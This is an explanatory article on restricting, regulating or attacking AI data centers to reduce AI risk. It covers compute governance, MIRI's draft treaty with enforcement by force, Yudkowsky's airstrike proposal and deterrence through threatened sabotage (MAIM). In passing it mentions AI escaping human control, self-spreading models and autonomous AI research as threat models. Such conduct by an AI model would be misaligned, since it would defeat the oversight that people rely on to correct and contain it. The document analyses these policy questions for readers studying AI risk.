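# Restricting, Regulating or Attacking AI Data Centers as a Response to AI Risk

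## Computing power and why it is a point of control

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train and run their most capable systems in data centers, which are industrial buildings that hold many thousands of specialized chips. Some data centers use as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Some people fear that advanced AI could help terrorists build biological weapons, or that humans could lose control of it, and want to reduce the risk by limiting the computing power these systems need. People in the field use the word "compute" for both computing power and the chips that supply it. Proposals range from reporting requirements for large projects to military strikes on data centers. Critics reply that AI systems owe their abilities as much to better methods, published models and ordinary hardware, so limits on large facilities are misdirected. Much of this disagreement is about facts,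 starting with how developers make a model and what they need to run it.

### How developers make a model

The leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. An algorithm sets the weights during training by comparing the network's output on an example with the right answer, then adjusting the weights slightly so that the next output is closer. The trained weights are the model, so anyone who has a copy of them can run it.

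The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, which gives it broad general knowledge. Post-training then adapts the model for use. People grade its answers, or a program checks them when the task has a verifiable solution, as in mathematics and code, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that score well. This stage has usually taken less compute than pre-training, but it now produces a growing share of developers' gains. Finally, developers add software around the model, such as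 a chat window, filters and tools for web access.

AI development has three technical inputs, compute, data and algorithms, and skilled people have to supply and combine them. Compute stands out because adding more of it has so reliably improved AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on "scaling laws", which shows that a network's error on its training task falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and network size grow. These laws are less reliable for predicting particular skills, which can appear suddenly. A better algorithm reaches the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed number of chips can produce more capable systems as methods improve.

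Researchers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest runs probably use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure that grows about fivefold a year, and the computing for one such run costs around $500 million. Better chips explain only a small part of that growth. Over the 13 years that Sastry and colleagues examined, the compute used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold, doubling about every six months, while the computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference by connecting more chips together, so training came to need today's large data centers. It is less clear how long this growth can continue. Bengio and colleagues give two figures for 2030 that do not match. One is a 125-fold increase, which forecasts suggest that energy, chips and data would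 allow, and the other is a roughly 3,000-fold increase if the trend holds. Fivefold annual growth would produce the first increase in three years and the second in five.

### Training and inference

Inference means running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. Running one copy takes very little compute compared with training. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of a few chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI should act before a dangerous model exists. The weights of the top openly downloadable models take up about a terabyte and fit on one consumer hard drive. Training leaves copies on many machines, and nobody has found a way to prove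 to a rival state that every copy is gone.

Sastry and colleagues reach a similar preference by considering ordinary regulation. Most safety law deals with products in use, but copies of a model are hard to find, thieves may steal one from its developer, and a single copy that designs a pathogen can do harm far from where it runs.

A company that serves the public, however, needs thousands of chips for inference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI, with around a billion users, used roughly half of its compute on inference in 2025. A measure that closes or slows large data centers therefore affects the everyday use of AI as well as the development of new models, but it may hardly affect someone who wants to run a single copy for a harmful purpose.

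The line between training and inference has also blurred. Developers now build "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and do better on hard problems with more compute at the time of use. Barnett grants that the sharp contrast between the two reflects today's methods and may not last. The change strengthens the case for controlling compute in one respect. If some ability were dangerous only with very long inference on a large cluster, controlling large clusters would still restrict it even after the weights had leaked.

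### The four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest AI input for governments to regulate, because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. They used their own judgment, not measurements, to rate compute on each of these properties against the other inputs and the finished model.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
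|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company statements to map 99 of them, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing hardware, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. The largest site has about 1,250 megawatts of computing hardware, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the notes to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026),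 Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find and can together account for substantial capacity. It also points out that one data center may run many jobs for many customers. Locating a data center therefore does not establish whether anyone is training a frontier model there.

Access to chips can be restricted because whoever holds a chip can refuse it to others, and two people cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Neither is true of a published algorithm, and the US government failed when it tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that they rent abroad. Epoch AI also estimates that five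 US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of their compute, so a government could cut either off through a handful of suppliers. But Epoch AI found that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top developers, so a measure limited to them would leave many chips unrestricted.

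Compute is quantifiable because a chip has a known top speed. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can calculate the most training it could have done in a given time. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At this rate, 100,000 H100s reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, 10,000 need nine or ten months, and 1,000 need almost eight years. The largest existing site could reach that total in roughly two days if it did nothing else. However, the amount of computation used in training only loosely predicts a model's capability. The calculation also depends on honest reporting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, without an independent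 technical check.

The supply chain is most concentrated in its early stages. ASML, a Dutch company, is the world's only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its position in AI chips is stronger than that figure suggests. TSMC both makes the logic wafers and joins them to the memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). All three memory firms have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to continue through 2027, so a buyer they turned away would struggle to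 find another source. Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia shipped about 65.5 percent of the AI computing power that the main sellers delivered in the last quarter of 2025, and Google about a fifth, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the compute at the end of the year was less than a year old. It also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At anything like this pace, a rule that covered only new chips would soon cover most of the world's AI compute. Older chips would remain outside the rule, and Barnett warns that even a small untracked share could, in absolute numbers, be enough for a large secret training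 run.

### From reporting duties to military strikes

The mildest measures require developers to provide information and take precautions. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. No publicly known model had exceeded that threshold by early 2024. The largest models probably have since, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

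Chip controls go further and restrict who may have the hardware. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI and of advanced equipment for making them, and it has since revised the rules. A building moratorium stops the construction of new data centers in a district or a whole country but leaves existing ones running. A cap forbids any training run above a compute threshold. In the version Barnett analyzes, countries would gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored sites, verify one another's compliance and restrict research that lets developers do more with less compute.

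Measures beyond that point involve force. Some strategists want rival states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The most drastic step is a kinetic strike, a physical military attack rather than a cyberattack. Barnett thinks an international ban might need military force behind it in extreme cases.

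These measures differ in how much evasion they can tolerate. A reporting rule that misses one project in ten still informs the government about the other nine. A worldwide ban on systems that could each cause a catastrophe may fail if a single project evades it, so compute must predict capability far more reliably for a ban than for a reporting rule.

Controlling large facilities may amount to controlling dangerous capability. Toth and Oprisa (2026) write in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier." Their company is trying to escape that dependence by training models on scattered small machines, but so far it has done this only with small models. Supporters of compute controls can also argue that somebody has to train a dangerous model before anyone can copy it, and that the first to do so will very likely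 need a large cluster.

Their opponents focus on what happens after a large facility first produces a new ability. Methods improve, developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download, and others train cheaper models on the outputs of stronger ones, which is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues judge that distillation and advances in training across separate sites have already made many projects less dependent on large central facilities. Sastry and colleagues, though interested in governing compute, concede that small specialized models could pose major risks that rules on large-scale compute would not address. For general-purpose models, much of the dispute is about how long it takes, after a large facility first produces a dangerous ability, for other people to get the same ability without one.

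## A treaty that caps computing power, backed by force

People who want a worldwide ban on training the most capable AI systems hope to prevent any facility from producing a dangerous ability. They mainly worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone, no matter who built it. Training the most capable systems still requires large clusters of chips, which are the part of AI development that a ban can restrict.

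### Yudkowsky's proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case to a wide audience in a March 2023 article for TIME. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about people, and that a laboratory might build a dangerous system without noticing. Engineers usually learn from failures, he argued, but nobody would survive a failure with superhuman AI to learn from it. AI research had taken more than 60 years to reach its 2023 capabilities, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

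He called instead for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the compute used to train any model, and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, the signatories should fear a war less than a breach of the halt, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

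Some critics took this as a call for violence, and some as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered both within two days. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that an advocate should say openly that the treaty does too, so that opponents can argue it is not worth using force. He explained that he meant the allies should destroy the data center by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also wanted the allies to announce the policy well in advance, because wars have started when one state misjudged what another would fight over.

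Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written in April 2026 after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He distinguishes violence by individuals from force used by known authorities under known rules, which people can predict and avoid. He condemns private violence and argues that it also wouldn't work. If one AI company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, and if one researcher disappeared, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later. He argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would save no one and would only delay everyone's death slightly. He similarly objects to local bans on data centers, because a superintelligence trained abroad would be just as deadly. He thinks an airstrike makes sense only to defend a ban that already holds everywhere else.

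### The draft agreement

Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI have since drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Earlier attempts include *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which paired a threshold that no state may exceed with another that triggers regulation. Scher and colleagues argue from a weaker premise than Yudkowsky's near-certainty, because they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at 10 percent or more. Their draft is also milder than Yudkowsky's proposal, because it would let data centers continue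 running existing models.

The United States and China would lead the treaty. According to Scher and colleagues, a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause without worldwide enforcement would probably fail within a couple of years. The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under it would inspect sites and update the limits as the field changed.

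The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU imposes extra duties, and probably less than a hundredth of what the largest runs now use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it. Its authors would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a stand-in and set the limit low.

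Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission. The developer hands over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause a run if it has concerns. It can also make exceptions, for example for medical systems or self-driving cars. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models have open weights, so governments cannot stop people from running them but may be able to stop large modifications.

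States would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into a monitored site. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters would send their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their final site. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give countries that wanted them a reason to join.

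Counting chips does not show what they are computing, so inspectors would also use cameras and power measurements, and would rerun some of the declared work to check that it matched. They could also make use of the fact that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. A site with slow cables could serve users but could not train a large model. Where no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that telling harmless from dangerous activity is one of the hard parts of verification. Better security features inside the chips might eventually allow remote checks. Scher and colleagues expect features that could withstand a hostile state to take another two to five years to develop, so the agreement would have to begin with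 inspectors on site.

If one member suspects another of a violation, the accused state has five days to explain itself. The Council can then order a challenge inspection of the suspected site, which the host must allow within 24 hours. Penalties start with extra monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. A state that strikes must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop, limit harm to civilians where practical, and claim no territory. A country that leaves the agreement must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains a possible target after that.

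The consensus rule weakens enforcement against the two leading members, the United States and China, where it matters most. A challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The same rule would presumably let either block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. Scher and colleagues compensate by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects and expecting each to run its own intelligence effort. In practice, each would be relying on its own spies and on the other's fear of superintelligence.

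### Why the agreement restricts research

A fixed cap on compute limits AI capability only if methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Barnett, one of the draft's co-authors, has since given a range from threefold to sixtyfold. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or just over one year at the sixtyfold rate. Authorities would have to keep lowering the limits and searching for smaller clusters. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

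A single invention may come without the warning that steady progress would give. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. An approach other than deep learning might need far less hardware still, and the agreement would fail if one did.

For these reasons the draft restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose systems, distributed training that could escape monitoring, new ways to make AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. Members could allow some of this work under supervision and would ban the rest, including teaching or publishing it. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or industrial robots, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that they see no other way to make a long halt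 work.

To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. This looks manageable if only the leading developers matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic training in the field. Scher and colleagues point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. However, the government imposed nuclear secrecy while few people had the knowledge, and it could also guard the nuclear material. The US government's failed attempt to contain the RSA algorithm in the 1970s may be the closer parallel. Barnett adds that if AI systems can do the research themselves,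 rules for human researchers will achieve much less.

### How governments could lose the option

Even governments that see no need for a halt today might want one later. Barnett describes fifteen developments, in four groups, that would make a halt harder or impossible, and judges how far each could be reversed.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
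| Control of hardware | Owners find ways around chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | |
| Strength of compute thresholds | | Distributed training advances; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer inference replace large training runs |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights get out; a model begins to spread and run on its own |
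| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts or conflicts divide the major states | |

In these ratings, which are one researcher's judgment, all five developments in the last column concern methods or finished models. Governments might still find scattered chips with enough effort, but they cannot make people forget an algorithm or withdraw every copy of a model. A treaty that restricts hardware therefore has its best chance of working before those developments occur, and would be much less effective afterward.

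Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could directly cause a catastrophe, substantially help build a model that would, or be modified to do either. In August 2026 he wrote that existing systems did not meet this definition, so his version of the halt lets people keep using them. But Yudkowsky had argued in April that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model able to find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser, could have brought down the US power grid if it had been misused or had escaped control. On a plain reading of Barnett's definition, such a model would already count as catastrophically dangerous. Governments would then also have to control inference, even on clusters of a few chips, which the draft agreement leaves alone.

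Because nobody can know in advance where the point of no return lies, Barnett wants governments to act early on measures that cost relatively little and don't require deciding on a halt. They could locate existing chips and require that new ones work only if they report their location. Small buyers could rent computing power from large data centers instead of owning chips. Governments could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections, and place resident inspectors with AI developers, as the United States does at nuclear plants.

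### Force against states that never signed

Arms control treaties ordinarily bind only the states that join them. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky concedes that an alliance prepared to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary, and cites Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. Osirak shows that states sometimes carry out such attacks, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it, so it is weak evidence that the law allows them.

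Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the speed of the threat may require a state to act first. This stretches the article, which refers to an armed attack that has occurred. Under their draft treaty, members also promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. A country that never joined would not be bound by that promise and could respond as it would to any other bombing.

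Supporters mainly answer that force may be necessary. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that military force may be needed against a state that presses ahead despite international pressure. Abecassis, who also co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. That comparison fits better than one with ordinary arms control. It also makes the policy depend on the members being right about the threat, because the state they attack may sincerely believe it is building something useful.

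The hardest case is a state with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He thinks the United States and China should tell North Korea that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for North Korea too, but he would go ahead with the strike despite the risk. He thinks a clear warning makes it less likely that a strike will be needed.

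The strength of this argument depends on how likely the data center is to cause a disaster. If it would almost certainly produce a superintelligence that kills everyone, then even a serious risk of nuclear war is the smaller danger. But Scher and colleagues ask readers to accept only a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI as a whole, which makes a much weaker case for a strike. The chance that one cluster in one country would cause extinction must be smaller, perhaps far smaller, and the coalition would have to weigh it against a war that its own strike might start. Someone could reasonably support the treaty and still reject this use of force.

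The draft also allows Protective Actions against members, so the United States and China could use force against each other, which raises the same problem on a larger scale. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent alternative, in which the two countries would install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. They left it out of the draft because they preferred to keep deterrence to a minimum.

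### Hidden clusters and secret state programs

Scher and colleagues think that authorities could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The table gives their estimates of how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the prohibited level and when authorities would have registered it. The third column extends the same arithmetic to 10²⁶ FLOP.

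| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

These times assume fast, low-precision arithmetic and are about two and a half times shorter than at the more cautious rate used earlier. At that speed, a cluster small enough to escape notice could break the rule within two weeks, but it would need three years to match the compute of today's largest runs. That gap gives the agreement a margin of safety against small-scale cheating, though algorithmic progress would shrink it every year. A violator might also link many small clusters through distributed training, which is one reason the draft restricts research on that technique.

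No government has tried this timetable. It also does not quite match the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, while the appendix allows up to two years for the smallest. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s had probably reached China illegally by late 2025. Even 100,000 of them, gathered in one place, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under two weeks, although a site of that size would be hard to hide.

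A government has more means of cheating than a smuggler. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret weapons program with tens of thousands of staff. Scher and colleagues argue that a large AI project would still leave traces in chip sales, power use and the movements of well-known researchers. They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, reasoning that people inside a secret project may fear what they are building.

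Military sites are a harder problem, because even an honest government has to convince its rivals that it is hiding nothing there. The draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive facilities, which makes the treaty easier to accept but also to evade. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But those inspectors were counting missiles, while inspectors under this treaty would have to establish what computers were doing. Scher and colleagues also admit that a small team trying a different approach to machine intelligence might need only ordinary hardware. Their system would be much better at catching a large secret project that used today's methods.

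### Political will and concentrated power

The treaty's proponents agree with their critics that no government is ready to sign. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025, and Yudkowsky said in 2023 that he did not expect his proposal to be adopted. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that political will often seems missing until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. In the meantime, it suggests smaller steps for the United States and China. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Later, they would negotiate limits that both could verify.

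On Barnett's account, waiting for a crisis is risky. An incident frightening enough to change governments' minds might well involve a model that is already catastrophically dangerous, and Barnett rates the creation of such a model as almost impossible to reverse. The best time for the treaty is therefore before the event most likely to produce support for it. Barnett also expects resistance to grow as people come to depend on AI and its developers gain money and influence. The small early steps would be useful in either case, since most involve finding out where the chips are and what developers are doing with them.

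Critics also fear that enforcing such a treaty would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that people in the 1940s and 1950s said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that governments then slowed the spread for decades without a world dictatorship. He argues that a ban on building superintelligence in an illegal data center would add very little to what nearly everyone is already forbidden to do. That is true of the cap on training but less true of the research rules, which would let officials question scientists about their work and punish them for publishing it.

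Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and propose to define them narrowly and use them openly. They think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in control of an obedient superintelligence. This argument is most persuasive to readers who expect someone to succeed in making superintelligence obey, but Scher and colleagues themselves think it more likely that nobody will control it. Their draft treaty would also give the US and Chinese governments a great deal of control. The Executive Council could amend the treaty for every member, and other countries could make suggestions, which the Council could ignore. New members could join the Council only if both the United States and China agreed.

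## Deterring rival AI projects by threatening sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on threats that rival governments could make without a treaty or other agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence, and that the threat would make the rival hold back.

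### Why states might threaten sabotage

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument for deterrence in reply to critics. If one state alone had superintelligence, its superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than others could respond. It might even become able to destroy a nuclear-armed rival without suffering retaliation. Promises of peaceful use would not reassure other governments, since no one could enforce them afterward. Those governments would therefore see the AI project as a threat to their survival before it had produced any weapons.

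Critics doubt that either leading country could get so far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state could widen such a gap through "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. If that research ran many times faster than human work, a lead of a few months could be worth years of ordinary progress. The research could also produce a system that nobody controls, threatening the state's allies as much as its enemies.

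Hendrycks and Khoja also think governments can already sabotage frontier projects more easily than developers can protect them. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of scarce hardware in large facilities, and most laboratories have weak defenses against spies. Better protection would take time and money away from research, so a developer that invested heavily in it would risk falling behind.

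The proposal sets out an escalation ladder of possible responses, from spying and covert interference to open attacks on facilities. The lower steps warn the rival and leave time to negotiate before anyone uses open force.

The proposal's supporters hope that these threats will eventually lead to inspections. Few governments would halt a project unless they could check that their rivals had halted too. Under MAIM, a state also has a selfish reason to accept inspectors, because a data center that visibly serves only consumers is a less likely target. States would at first rely on spies to check on each other, and could gradually add agreed measures such as chip location reports and AI-assisted inspections. As in the draft treaty, the rules would be backed by force, but under MAIM the threats come before the agreement.

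### Prediction and advice

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that states will sabotage threatening AI projects. They also advise states to keep such sabotage possible and to prepare for it in an orderly way. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the prediction and the advice were hard to tell apart. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, replied that the prediction rests on present conditions, in which AI projects depend on a few large sites and rivals have both the means and the motive to disrupt them. The advice, according to the commenter, is to keep projects vulnerable to sabotage by rivals even after technology makes it possible to hide or protect them.

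Under that advice, states would tell one another which projects they could not tolerate, avoid fortifying their own data centers, and build them in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a government that favors MAIM should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see what it is doing. But weaker security would also help criminals and other governments steal model weights.

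Delaney tried to estimate how likely the prediction is to come true, assuming China is the saboteur and the United States is the leader.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays US AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |
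| All three | about 25% |

The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, the outcome that carries most of the risk of a major war. The figures are one analyst's judgments, and the steps affect one another. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. The middle step also fits poorly with successful deterrence, in which the United States would hold back without China attacking.

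The value of the advice depends partly on whether the two countries would sabotage each other's projects anyway. If so, clear warnings and agreed limits could make the process less dangerous. Otherwise, planning for sabotage could make it more likely by giving frightened leaders a prepared option. Delaney lists contingency war plans among the policies that supporters of MAIM should want, because leaders might suddenly decide to stop a rival.

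Someone who accepts the prediction may still reject the advice. Delaney compares a nuclear war that grows out of MAIM, a slowdown negotiated by the United States and China, and a race that the United States wins because China does not interfere. Choosing between policies requires a view on how bad nuclear war would be, how much a delay would improve the chance of making superintelligence safe, and how a future shared with China compares with one that the United States dominates. Someone who thinks safety is almost impossible without a long pause has much more reason to accept some risk of war to get one than someone who thinks developers will probably manage without it.

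### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the United States and the Soviet Union each expected the other to destroy it in a second strike if it attacked. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made this deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly meets none of them.

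| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Threatened sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Visible red line | A missile launch is a distinct event that the other side can detect | AI improves by degrees, partly in secret |
| Credible threat | A country already under nuclear attack has little left to lose by answering | The saboteur moves first and may start a war |
| Survivable retaliation | Enough weapons survive a first strike to answer it | The saboteur needs no surviving force, but the rival's project has to remain vulnerable |
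| After an attack | Both countries are devastated | The victim can rebuild, move the work elsewhere or strike back |

A developer can add chips and enlarge training runs a little at a time, leaving rivals no obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the red line. Delaney considers even that line fuzzy because AI can take over research gradually. Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, objects that recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years.

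They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold. But Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same policy, from the 2018 US nuclear posture review, as a reason why China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If a vague nuclear threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centers.

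The United States could strengthen that protection by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifying its data centers and concealing its progress. Wildeford and Delaney, who describe this strategy, call it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The defender who commented on their article accepted that threatening all-out retaliation was a plausible but destabilizing way to escape MAIM. To attempt sabotage, China would then have to fear American superintelligence more than war with the United States.

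Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM should not be judged by the standards of MAD. The saboteur acts before the rival's project is finished, so its threat does not depend on weapons that survive a first strike, or even on the rival finding out who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. That comparison is closer than MAD but not reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

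MIRI's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against the conditions for any kind of deterrence, which avoids the dispute over the nuclear comparison. The deterring state must communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to imposing consequences on anyone who crosses it. MIRI concludes that MAIM in its current form falls short of these conditions.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, point out that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. The state might therefore keep going and hope that the sabotage fails, which is a particular weakness of this kind of deterrence.

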